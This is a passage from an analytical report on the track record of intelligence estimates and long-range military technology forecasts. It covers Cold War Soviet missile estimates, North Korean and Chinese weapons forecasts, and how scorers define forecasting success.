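| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |
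| November 1970 | 1,350–2,100 in later years | 1,601 |

The estimate of "up to 500" missiles was a ceiling, so an actual force of four does not strictly contradict it. But the December 1957 estimate also gave 100 missiles for mid-1959, and officials and the press read the ceilings as forecasts.

The agencies disagreed sharply about the same evidence. During a long pause in Soviet ICBM testing in 1958–59, Air Force analysts thought the Soviets had solved their problems and were already deploying missiles, while analysts in the CIA, Army and Navy correctly thought the missile was in trouble. In June 1961 the Air Force still forecast up to 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviets reached in 1971. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, came closer on ICBMs but did poorly on medium-range missiles. The assumptions analysts brought to the evidence evidently mattered a great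 deal. The Air Force was also arguing for its own bombers and missiles, so its dissents deserved more suspicion than the Army's.

Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviets had deployed only a few of their clumsy first ICBMs. They were waiting for a better one.

### The underestimates of the 1960s

Satellites gave the agencies a good count of existing missiles, and their forecasts for the next year or two became accurate, but their forecasts for five or more years ahead became far too low. All four ranges from 1963 to 1966 in the table were below the true numbers, and the high end of the 1964 range was about half the true number.

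Analysts reasoned that a few hundred protected missiles would be enough to deter an American attack, and that the Soviets would stop there. In 1964 they wrote, without dissent, that they did not think the Soviets would try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter and was already building more than 1,000 ICBMs. The four misses come from the same assumption about Soviet intentions, so they count as little more than one miss. The 1970 range contained the outcome but was 750 missiles wide, which Garthoff calls too broad to be of much use.

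The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made these underestimates famous in two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*. He compared the Pentagon's yearly forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the early 1960s onward with what the Soviets later deployed, and found that even the high end of most forecasts was too low. He was arguing against the popular belief that the Pentagon always exaggerates the threat and so drives an arms race.

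Critics objected that his series starts after the missile gap and so leaves out the worst overestimates. They also objected that it counts only launchers and bombers, although some of the largest overestimates of the late 1960s concerned other things. Garthoff's record supports both objections. The agencies expected the Soviets to have missiles with several independently aimed warheads sooner than they did, and raised the possibility that the Soviets would build as many as 7,000 missile-defense launchers. A 1972 treaty and its 1974 protocol then limited each side to 100, so nobody can say how many the Soviets would have built without the limit.

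Wohlstetter's finding holds for launchers in the 1960s, but it is not a general rule for correcting American estimates, because someone who scored the estimates from 1955 to 1961 would have found the opposite bias with equally good data.

### The overestimates that followed

By the early 1970s it was clear that the forecasts had been too low. In response, the agencies reconsidered what the Soviets wanted, and many officials grew alarmed that Soviet missiles might be accurate enough to destroy the American Minuteman ICBMs in their silos in a surprise attack.

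Analysts underestimated Soviet missile accuracy in the early 1970s and overestimated it from 1977 to 1980. In 1973 they expected a high threat to Minuteman by 1982. In 1978 they moved the date up to 1980–81, and by the 1984–85 estimate they had pushed it back to the early 1990s. Garthoff suggests that the overestimate was "perhaps in part" overcompensation for the earlier error, but he gives more weight to Soviet missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978, which had gone better than analysts expected. So part of the swing was a reasonable response to evidence that later proved misleading.

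Every annual National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet strategic forces from 1974 to 1986 overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernize. Of 17 new or improved systems, US intelligence agencies predicted the first deployment too early for ten and too late for only one. In 1972 they expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, but the first few appeared in 1988. From 1978 to 1985, even the low end of their estimated range for Soviet warheads on long-range missiles was above the true number.

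In 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, let a panel of hard-line outsiders, known as Team B, write a competing estimate from the same secret data. Team B complained that the National Intelligence Estimates of 1974 and 1975 were too complacent. Former estimators disagree about whether it was right. Ford (1993), in *Estimative Intelligence*, wrote that the exercise showed that the agencies had been underestimating the goals and pace of the Soviet program. Garthoff concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. For example, the panel forecast 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and the Soviets had 235.

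Ford's verdict fits the forecasts of the 1960s, while Garthoff's fits the decade after the panel reported. Team B had identified a real tendency to underestimate, but by 1974 the agencies were already overestimating at least the pace of new weapons, so raising those estimates further made them less accurate.

### The 1995 and 1998 missile warnings

After the Cold War, attention moved to missiles in smaller countries. In November 1995 US agencies judged that, for the next 15 years, no country beyond the established nuclear powers would develop or otherwise acquire a ballistic missile that could threaten the contiguous 48 states. Many members of Congress thought this too relaxed and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary. *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* (Spencer, 1999), a defense of the commission from the Heritage Foundation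 think tank, quotes the main warning of its July 1998 report: a country with a well-developed industry for building Scud-type missiles could reach ICBM range "within about five years of deciding to do so". The commission added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

On 31 August 1998 North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1, and the commission looked prescient. But the rocket failed to put its satellite in orbit, and North Korea did not fly an ICBM until 4 July 2017. That missile, the Hwasong-14, could reach Alaska. A second flight on 28 July suggested that it could also reach part of the contiguous United States, and on 29 November the larger Hwasong-15 showed enough range to reach all of it, at least with a light payload.

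Neither group gave probabilities, so a scorer has to supply them. Suppose three readers in 1998 each stated the chance that a given country would have flown a missile able to reach the 48 states by the end of 2003, 2010 and 2017. Their probabilities are invented to match what each reader might have taken from the reports. The last two columns give the average Brier score over the three dates for North Korea and then for Iran. The commission had placed both countries in the same five-year category, but Iran had flown no such missile by 2017.

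| Reader | 2003 | 2010 | 2017 | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| believes the commission and assumes the country has already decided | 50% | 80% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| believes the 1995 estimate and is less sure after 2010 | 1% | 5% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| believes the 1995 estimate and expects no change after 2010 | 1% | 5% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.002 |

On North Korea, a reader alarmed by the estimates and one who expected no change did equally badly. The alarmed reader was wrong about 2003 and 2010, and the other was wrong about 2017. The 1995 judgment was right because its 15 years ended in 2010, but it did not help an official planning a missile defense that would take 20 years to build and have to work in 2017. On Iran, the alarmed reader did worse than chance.

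The verdict on each report also changes with the wording.

Spencer complains that the 1995 estimate covered only the 48 contiguous states. Including Alaska and Hawaii would not have made it wrong if it is judged by successful flights, since North Korea had none by 2010. Including them might have made it wrong if it is judged by what North Korea could have built. In 1999 the agencies wrote that North Korea "could convert" the Taepo Dong-1 into an ICBM that would carry a light payload to the United States, so by that standard the threat existed less than four years after the 1995 estimate.

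The 1995 estimate also predicted that flight testing would "normally" give at least five years' warning before a missile entered service. North Korea declared its nuclear force complete on 29 November 2017, less than five months after its first ICBM flight. If that claim is true, the warning counted from that flight was years shorter than predicted. Counting from the 1998 rocket launch, the United States had 19 years of warning. Because of the word "normally", the prediction would not be strictly wrong in either case.

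The commission's five-year forecast counted from a government's decision to build an ICBM. If North Korea had decided by 1998, the forecast was about 14 years too early. If Kim Jong Un made the decision after he took power at the end of 2011, it was about right. The commission expected the United States to miss the decision, so outsiders could not score the forecast. It was reasonable as a warning of how little notice there might be, and it fits the speed of the 2017 tests, but many readers took it as a prediction that the missiles were about five years away.

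In the next NIE, in September 1999, the agencies changed their approach by considering sea-launched missiles, foreign help and the conversion of space rockets, and by writing more about what countries could do. They judged that North Korea was more likely to use the larger Taepo Dong-2 as its ICBM. That rocket failed on its first flight in 2006, and the missiles North Korea flew in 2017 were different designs. The agencies also judged that Iran would probably test a space rocket by 2010 that it could convert into an ICBM. Iran did launch a satellite in 2009, but it had not turned the launcher into an ICBM by 2017. Spencer thought the 1999 estimate was much better than the 1995 one, though still too mild. However, the 1995 estimate was more accurate about what North Korea and Iran would have by 2010.

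### China's J-20 fighter

In July 2009 Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, defended his decision to stop buying the F-22 stealth fighter. He told an audience in Chicago that China was projected to have no fifth-generation aircraft, the F-22's class, by 2020 and only a handful by 2025. China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew in January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing. It entered service in 2017, and China had built more than 200 by 2025.

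Gates applied the word "comparable" to the Chinese aircraft of 2025, and its meaning is open to argument. Early J-20s flew with older engines, and nobody outside the two air forces can say how the J-20 compares with the F-22 in combat. But his forecast of numbers was badly wrong under any definition that counts the J-20. A better forecast was publicly available. In November 2009 He Weirong, a deputy commander of the Chinese air force, said on state television that a new-generation fighter would enter service in eight to ten years, meaning 2017–2019. Officials sometimes boast about schedules, but He Weirong knew his program. Gates's projection also suited a budget decision he had already made, and Montgomery and Mount would advise extra suspicion in such cases.

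### China's warheads

US forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal were much too high for decades, then too low, and may now be too high again. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists most of these forecasts. The 1984 and 1999 forecasts came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the rest from the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military.

| Forecast made in | Forecast | What happened |
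|---|---|---|
| 1984 | more than 800 warheads by 1994 | the Pentagon still counted only the low 200s in 2020 |
| 1999 | more than 460 by 2020 | low 200s in 2020 |
| 2020 | at least double the low 200s within a decade | passed 400 by 2022 |
| 2021 | up to 700 by 2027 and 1,000 by 2030 | about 620 in 2026 |
| 2022 | about 1,500 by 2035 | still open |
| 2025 | more than 1,000 by 2030 | still open |

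The 2020 forecast was literally correct, since more than 400 warheads is at least double the low 200s. But any reader who planned for about 400 warheads in 2030 expected that number eight years too late. Some of the jump may come from a starting count that was too low. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) puts China's 2019 stockpile at about 290 warheads, well above the Pentagon's figure for 2020.

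In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes him approvingly and argues that the Pentagon's estimates are habitually too low. But China fell short of the forecasts of 1984 and 1999 by more than half, which contradicts the general's claim. Senator Tom Cotton, whom Schneider also quotes, concluded from the recent underestimates that "it's fair to assume that China will move even faster".

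China's production of nuclear warheads seems to have slowed. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and described production as slower than before. The stockpile had previously grown by an estimated 100 warheads a year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The Pentagon kept its forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which Korda thinks is increasingly plausible. To get from 620 in mid-2026 to 1,000 at the end of 2030, China would have to add about 84 a year, close to its earlier pace. Kristensen and colleagues think China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads by then, but would need new production to add another 1,000 by 2035.

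These forecasts will be hard to score in 2030 because the Pentagon has referred to "deliverable" warheads in one report and "operational" ones in another. Published estimates are also not fully independent of one another. Kristensen and colleagues say they can reach the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos, and they warn that governments and researchers often build on each other's numbers without telling the reader. Three sources that all give a figure of 620 may therefore rest on a single estimate. An analyst who counts a rival's AI chips from several published estimates faces the same problem and should find out where each number came from.

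### Accountability ping-pong

In each of these histories, analysts or their critics tried to correct a known error, and some of them ended up making the opposite one. Tetlock and Mellers call this pattern "accountability ping-pong". An agency blamed for missing a threat warns more readily, and when it is then blamed for a false alarm, it becomes reluctant to warn. They describe the lesson analysts take from each round as "don't make the last mistake".

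An agency that lowers its standard for warning after missing a threat changes how much evidence it needs, but doesn't improve the evidence or its reasoning. Suppose an agency watches 100 suspicious programs, of which 20 are real threats. Under a strict standard, it warns about 10 of the 20 and raises false alarms about 8 of the other 80. After a scandal over a missed program, it lowers its standard and might now catch 17 of the 20, but with 32 false alarms. Another scandal, over a war or a costly weapon that nobody needed, would push it back to the strict standard. To catch 17 with only 8 false alarms, it would need better sources or better analysis. In Brier score terms, changing the standard changes the agency's bias but not its discrimination.

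Estimators usually have more incentive to warn of a threat than to play it down. Garthoff writes that Cold War estimators leaned toward the worst plausible case because they thought that underestimating a threat could bring disaster, while overestimating it would merely waste money on extra insurance. This would explain why agencies exaggerate, but not the low forecasts of the 1960s. Fear of blame can explain those, since they came just after the missile gap had embarrassed the people who had believed in it.

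The evidence for ping-pong is still mostly timing, and there are other explanations. In the 1950s analysts overestimated heavy bombers and underestimated medium ones at the same time. A single change in willingness to warn cannot produce both errors, but mirror-imaging accounts for them. Forecasters also tend to extend the latest trend. An underestimate becomes obvious when a rival builds quickly, and a forecaster who projects that pace forward will be too high as soon as the rival slows down, whether or not anyone blamed him for the underestimate. The recent forecasts of Chinese warheads may turn out to be an example.

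The best-documented case of blame changing an estimate is the shift in U.S. estimates of the missile threat between 1995 and 1999. Members of Congress criticized the 1995 estimate and appointed a commission to produce another, and the 1999 National Intelligence Estimate was closer to the commission's view. But North Korea's 1998 launch had also given the agencies a good reason to worry more.

Agencies can also learn from a failure without overcorrecting, as Miller found for the nuclear estimates after 1958. Evaluators can test an agency's claim to have learned by counting its missed threats and false alarms before and after the failure. If missed threats fall but false alarms rise to match, the agency has only lowered its threshold for warning.

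## Long-range forecasts of military technology

Analysts who forecast the number of Soviet missiles or Chinese warheads were estimating what one country would have, usually within a decade or so. Other forecasters have tried to predict which technologies would exist anywhere in the world 10 to 30 years ahead. A few researchers have checked those predictions and report success rates from 10% to 89%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each researcher counted as a success, so a figure such as "76% accurate" means little without the definition used.

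### Forecasts for 2020

The most favorable results come from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Kott was then the chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020 and kept five that named specific technologies: a newsmagazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, papers from an Army planning project called Army After Next, and a 1991 adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements from these works, for example that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions, or that swarms of armed drones would destroy many ground targets.

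Kott and Perconti counted a statement as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a complete system that had passed its tests, a company that offered one for sale, or an armed force that was using one, even as an experiment. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1, giving partial credit to forecasts that were partly right. At least four of them rated each statement. When the raters disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally chose the prevailing rating and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

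The average rating was 0.76. Statements about sensors (0.95), cyber and electronic warfare (0.94) and command systems (0.81) were rated highest. Ratings were lower for long-range fire (0.75), protection (0.67), vehicles and aircraft (0.66) and direct-fire weapons such as tank guns (0.50). The information technologies averaged 0.87 and the physical ones 0.65, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

Part of the gap comes from how the list was put together. The direct-fire group includes O'Hanlon's forecast that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons and two other writers' forecast that aircraft would shoot down aircraft with lasers. These can't both be true, and two forecasts about electromagnetic guns also contradict each other. But the physical group has 43 statements, so even two more hits would raise its average only to about 0.70.

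Some of the information forecasts were also very easy. One was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Another, from the end of the 1990s, was that satellites and aircraft like JSTARS, an American radar plane, would track enemy forces. JSTARS had already done this in the 1991 Gulf War.

In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a summary for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". The higher figures come from two looser definitions. Counting statements that were at least half true gives 81%, and counting those that pointed to a promising line of research still receiving money gives 89%. Kott and Perconti themselves judged which statements met the last definition, and as heads of an Army laboratory they had a say in which lines of research received money.

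### What the forecasters missed

Kott and Perconti scored only the technologies that forecasters had named. They did not count false negatives, the technologies that arrived but that none of the forecasters they studied had predicted, and they call this a profound limitation.

In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a study for the Army called STAR21. Most of it looked about 15 years ahead, and one part looked about 30 years ahead. Senior Army scientists later graded STAR21's treatment of 104 topics for a National Defense University paper, *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21 Report* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008). They gave STAR21 a C overall.

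| Verdict in 2008 | Topics listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| about right | 28 | computer speed, biosensors |
| progress slower than forecast | 27 | electromagnetic guns, automatic target recognition |
| wrong | 23 | forward-based manufacture of computer chips |
| progress faster than forecast | 6 | computer memory, photonics |
| missed | 22 | the wireless revolution, small drones, robots for handling roadside bombs |

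STAR21 was about right on roughly a third of the topics it discussed, far below the 76% for forecasts written in the same decade. The grading was stricter, though, because a technology that existed but had progressed more slowly than forecast did not count as right.

The most serious misses were in information technology, the field where Kott and Perconti found forecasters most accurate. STAR21 foresaw computer networks on the battlefield but missed the World Wide Web, and its technology chapters missed the spread of handheld GPS receivers. An Air Force study published in 1995 included the internet, wireless networks and handheld GPS, but by then the public was already using web browsers. Forecasters may be good at naming information technologies that will arrive and still miss the most important ones, which is worse for a government worried about surprise than predicting technologies that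 never arrive.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright had a panel of technologists rate these forecasts for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication met that standard, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, including defense. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

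In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight judges rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation for months or years was rated worst, and cheap, effective ground-based missile defense was also among the bottom four.

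Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 innovations is one of the few long-range sets that give some hint of the forecasters' probabilities. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the 100 were more likely than those, each must have had a probability above 83%. About 45% of the 100 came true, so on this reading Kahn and Wiener were overconfident by at least 38 points, more than the officials in Friedman's survey.

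Accuracy differed sharply between fields. Kahn and Wiener may have been well calibrated on computers, where they were a little over 83% confident and 80% of their forecasts came true. But they were equally confident in the other fields, where their forecasts were less accurate.

Muehlhauser thinks this reading is probably correct, but there is some reason to doubt it. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and they introduced the list by saying that "a responsible opinion can be found" to support each item. Muehlhauser also considers a softer reading, on which they gave each innovation they agreed with something like a 65–90% chance, but they were overconfident on that reading too.

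### Whether and when

A forecast of a new weapon contains two claims, that someone will build it and that it will arrive around a certain date. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored these separately. They called a forecast "realized" if the event happened at all, and successful if the event missed the forecast date by no more than 30% of the forecast period. A forecast made in 1990 for an event in 2000 was successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

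Only two of the nine attributes the study tested, the forecasting method and the time horizon, clearly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones. According to Kott and Perconti's summary of the study, the success rate was 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for those 11 or more years ahead.

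Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. They based the first claim on the finding that experts produced the most forecasts that were eventually realized. This is a lenient test, because a forecast can be decades late and still count as realized, and it is more likely to be realized the longer the scorer waits.

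A forecast's grade can depend heavily on when it is scored. In 1992, STAR21 expected a lot from neural networks. In 2008, the Army's scientists put them on both the "overestimated" and the "wrong" lists and said that they had not taken hold in the Army. That grade was fair for a forecast with a 15-year horizon, but the forecasters had picked an important technology, which is now the basis of the leading AI models.

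Forecasters can use simple arithmetic to separate whether a rival will build a weapon from when it will. The probability that the rival has one by 2030 is the probability that it ever builds one times the probability that, if it does, it finishes by 2030. An expert who puts these at 90% and 40% should give 36% for 2030. If she says only that she is 90% sure the rival will build one, a minister may think she means by 2030.

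*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, applied the 30% rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead in 16 documents. The forecasts covered population, the economy and energy as well as technology. Mullins and her team found enough evidence to verify 435 of the 761 forecasts. Among technology forecasts, 47 of 128 (37%) succeeded.

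In her results, the success rate was 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for 11–20 years and 36% for more than 20 years. The 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so a constant success rate means that errors in the dates grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. Her results may therefore be consistent with the earlier finding about horizons.

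Mullins also found that expert forecasts succeeded 16% of the time, against 48% for forecasts based on quantitative trends. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, and half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on population growth. Populations change slowly, so trends should work well on them. The RAND report was also hard to interpret. One of its forecasts was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although American troops had carried the bazooka since 1942.

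Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. But researchers can calculate an error in years only for events that have happened, so the full set of forecasts probably leaned too early.

In the 2008 grades for technologies that STAR21 discussed, slower progress than forecast was also more than four times as common as faster progress. The 22 topics that STAR21 missed are errors in the opposite direction. These results don't support a standard correction, such as adding three years to every date.

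Electromagnetic guns, which fire projectiles with electric current instead of explosives, were repeatedly delayed. STAR21 overestimated their progress. The Army scientists interviewed in 2008 thought the weapon was still about 20 years away, though the artillery might have it by 2025 if a planned demonstration succeeded. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* reports that the Navy canceled its own program in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years. A 1992 forecast that someone would eventually field such a gun could still prove correct.

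### From "exists" to "in service on time"

The success rates fall as the rules get stricter.

| What counts as a success | Forecasts scored | Share |
|---|---|---|
| still a promising line of research | Kott and Perconti's 81 | 89% |
| at least half true | the same 81 | 81% |
| average rating, with partial credit | the same 81 | 76% |
| entirely true | the same 81 | about 69% |
| good and timely, by a panel's average rating | Kahn and Wiener's 100 | about 45% |
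| within 30% of the forecast period | 32 from Kahn and Wiener's book | 37.5% |
| within 30% of the forecast period | Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more | 14% |
| more than $10 billion in sales | 40 breakthroughs picked by *MIT Technology Review* | 10% |

Only the first four rows cover the same set of forecasts. The 69% is derived from the counts and average published in Kott and Perconti's paper, which does not report the figure. Those numbers fit 56 entirely true statements, ten partly true ones and 15 false ones.

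The last row comes from *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, which concludes that the magazine's forecasts were worse than Kahn and Wiener's. The two results are not comparable, because reaching $10 billion in sales is a much harder test than winning a panel's approval.

Nobody has rescored the 81 statements by whether an armed force had the technology in regular service by 2020. Kott and Perconti didn't use this test because they wanted to assess forecasts of technology, not of wars and budgets, and armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it. But using it could change the results a great deal. If a quarter of the 56 entirely true statements described things that in 2020 were only tested prototypes, products on sale or experiments, the share in service would be 52%. If half did, it would be 35%.

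A rule about dates would lower the score further, because Kott and Perconti accepted anything that arrived "in 2020 or earlier". One 1996 forecast was that drones would carry out many tasks, including attacks, and American drones were firing missiles in Afghanistan in 2001. The forecast was correct if it meant "by 2020 at the latest". If it meant "around 2020", its date was 19 years too late, and it would fail the 30% rule, which would require the event to fall between 2013 and 2027. A planner who expected armed drones around 2020 would have been badly surprised, even though the forecast counts as a success.

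### Why a success rate is not calibration

Most of these forecasters gave no probabilities to compare with the outcomes. With a 76% success rate, the 1990s forecasters would have been underconfident if they were 60% sure of their forecasts on average, and overconfident if they were 95% sure.

O'Hanlon discussed uncertainty at length, and many other forecasts came with conditions. Kott and Perconti removed the conditions, so a statement that a technology might be available if certain research went well became a statement that it would be. This makes the forecasts easier to rate but removes the evidence of how confident the forecasters were. It is also unfair to careful forecasters, who are penalized as much for a failed "might" as careless ones are for a failed "will".

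The raters already knew what had been invented when they read the forecasts. They had to interpret short phrases from the 1990s, and a rater who knows of a system that roughly fits a phrase is likely to read the phrase as describing it. Kott and Perconti say that the raters had to make assumptions about what the forecasters meant, usually without stating them. Lehner and colleagues reduced this problem by hiding the forecasts from the people who judged the outcomes. The raters were not always generous, though. Six of the seven who rated the forecast that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors gave it half credit and the seventh gave it none, although the US Marines had been flying the tilt-rotor Osprey in war zones for years.

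The difficulty of the forecasts is also unmeasured. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought Kahn and Wiener's innovations were, so it's hard to say how surprising a success was. The 81 statements can't show discrimination either, because only about five are predictions that something will not happen. A forecaster who named every weapon then under development would have had many successes without telling a planner which weapons to prepare for.

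### One country's secret program

Kott and Perconti wrote for people who manage research. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) argues that better forecasting would have stopped the US Army from starting the Future Combat Systems, an ambitious family of vehicles and weapons, decades before the technology was ready. Research managers making such decisions can reasonably ask whether a technology will exist anywhere. It is harder to forecast when a particular rival will have it, which is what a minister may want to know.

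A forecast that someone in the world will build a certain weapon is more likely to come true than a forecast that a particular rival will. If ten countries and companies are each trying to build it, and each has an independent 20% chance of succeeding by 2035, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Forecasting when a rival will match a leading country's technology requires forecasting both when the leader will succeed and how long the rival will lag behind. If the first forecast is typically off by four years and the second by three, and the errors are independent, the forecast of the rival's date will typically be off by √(4² + 3²), or five years. Once the leader has the technology, only the lag is uncertain. Analysts forecasting the Soviet bomb after 1945 knew that a bomb could be built, but most were still years off on the date.

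The 2018 study also excluded most of what makes a secret program hard to judge. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and technologies so sensitive that open literature could not show whether they existed. They report that relying on open literature otherwise caused few problems, which is believable for laser-guided shells. In forecasts about a secretive government's weapons, the excluded cases may be the ones that matter, and the scorer may not know the outcome by the deadline.

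They also leave out political decisions, which they think forecasters should treat separately. A forecast of one country's program can't leave out these decisions, since a government able to build a weapon may choose not to. Mistaken beliefs about such choices probably caused most of the false alarms in the 1957 and 1958 nuclear estimates.

Trend extrapolation, the best method for forecasting dates, needs a series of past measurements. Kott has fitted a trend to weapons from longbows to modern tanks. The energy a weapon can direct at its target, per unit of time and weapon weight, doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and has doubled about every 15 years since. He fitted the curve to weapons that already existed, so it has not yet been tested as a forecast. The curve also covers weapons worldwide, and an analyst drawing a similar one for a single rival would need figures that the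 rival may be hiding.

The 87% accuracy rate for forecasts of information technologies does not necessarily apply to forecasts of AI. A forecast counted as correct if at least one developed country had tested, sold or tried out the technology by 2020, and the list leaves out technologies the forecasters failed to imagine. AI also depends on physical infrastructure such as chip factories and power plants, and forecasts of AI have their own track record.

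## How often technological shocks were foreseen

Kott and Perconti, like the others who scored long-range forecasts, checked lists of predictions to see which came true. Journalists and politicians usually start instead with an event that shocked people and ask who foresaw it. They call such events "Sputnik moments", after the first satellite, and often cite them as proof that experts cannot foresee a rival's technology. Ron Lehman, a former US arms control director, disagrees, writing in *“Sputnik-like” Events* that few such surprises are totally unexpected, though their consequences often differ from what people anticipated.

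To test whether a technological shock was foreseen, it helps to ask whether people who knew the subject judged it possible, whether it happened within the time they gave, and whether they expected the public and political reaction.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October 1957. US estimates of the time contradict the many accounts that still say the launch took the US government by surprise. The table draws on two National Intelligence Estimates from the CIA, *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955) and *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957), also known as NIE 11-5-57. The other entries come from CIA files published in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the agency's own journal.

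| Date | Judgment about a Soviet satellite |
|---|---|
| December 1955 | the Soviets could have a simple one by 1958 and one that gathers scientific data by 1963 |
| January 1956 | they could launch in late 1956 or early 1957 if they spared no cost |
| October 1956 | they could launch a small one in early 1957 |
| March 1957 (NIE 11-5-57) | they could orbit one in 1957 and would probably make a major effort to be first |
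| July 1957 | the evidence is too thin to give a probability for any date |

Analysts clearly judged a Soviet satellite launch possible, but whether they got the date right depends on what they were claiming. In March 1957 the agencies judged that the Soviets probably intended to launch a satellite and, separately, that they were capable of doing so in 1957. They never combined the two judgments into a forecast of a launch. CIA reviewers acknowledged this in May 1958, writing that they were proud the estimate had proved valid, "yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite."

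Like the 2007 judgment about Iran's uranium, the capability claim could have been right even if no launch had followed. The estimate looks less impressive as a forecast of the launch itself. A reader who took "probably" to mean 65%, and who gave a major effort an even chance of reaching orbit by the end of the year, would have put the chance of a launch in 1957 at about a third. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.46, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. These probabilities are invented, but they are consistent with the estimate's wording.

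According to the National Security Council (1957) minutes, CIA director Allen Dulles told the council six days after Sputnik's launch that the agencies had estimated in November 1956 that the Soviets could launch "any time after November 1957". Sputnik came a month earlier than that. The November 1957 date matches neither the October 1956 judgment nor the March 1957 estimate, so Dulles or the note-taker may have made a mistake.

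Other satellite dates in the two estimates were too late. Sputnik 3, which carried a dozen scientific instruments, reached orbit in May 1958, five years before the date the 1955 estimate gave for a satellite of that kind. In March 1957 the agencies gave 1963–65 for a satellite with substantial value for military reconnaissance, but the first successful Soviet one flew in 1962. At the October meeting Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, conceded that the Soviets were better at long-range rocketry than the administration had thought.

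Clues accumulated over the summer of 1957 but led to no firm forecast. In April analysts saw preparations at a test range that could have been for a satellite or a missile. In July a Soviet scientist told a colleague that the launch would come "this September or October". On 30 September, however, the CIA issued a report that made the launch seem further off, because another Soviet scientist had said the satellite was still being tested.

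Eloise Page, who ran the CIA's intelligence collection on Sputnik, recalled years later that by May 1957 she had known it would launch between 20 September and 4 October. The colonel who headed the agency's missile analysts refused to circulate this because he did not believe what the Soviets said, and he lost a bet with her over it. Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that predicted a September or October launch. Hindsight may have made Page's memory more precise, so the July report is more reliable evidence. The colonel's distrust was also more reasonable than it sounds, since Soviet boasts about missiles soon helped create the mistaken belief in a missile gap.

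Several officials foresaw the reaction to Sputnik. Richard Bissell, an aide to Dulles, advised in September 1954 that the United States should launch a satellite first for prestige. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, then a presidential assistant, called the effort to launch first "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Herbert Scoville, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, warned in April 1956 that American scientific prestige would be seriously damaged if the Soviets went first.

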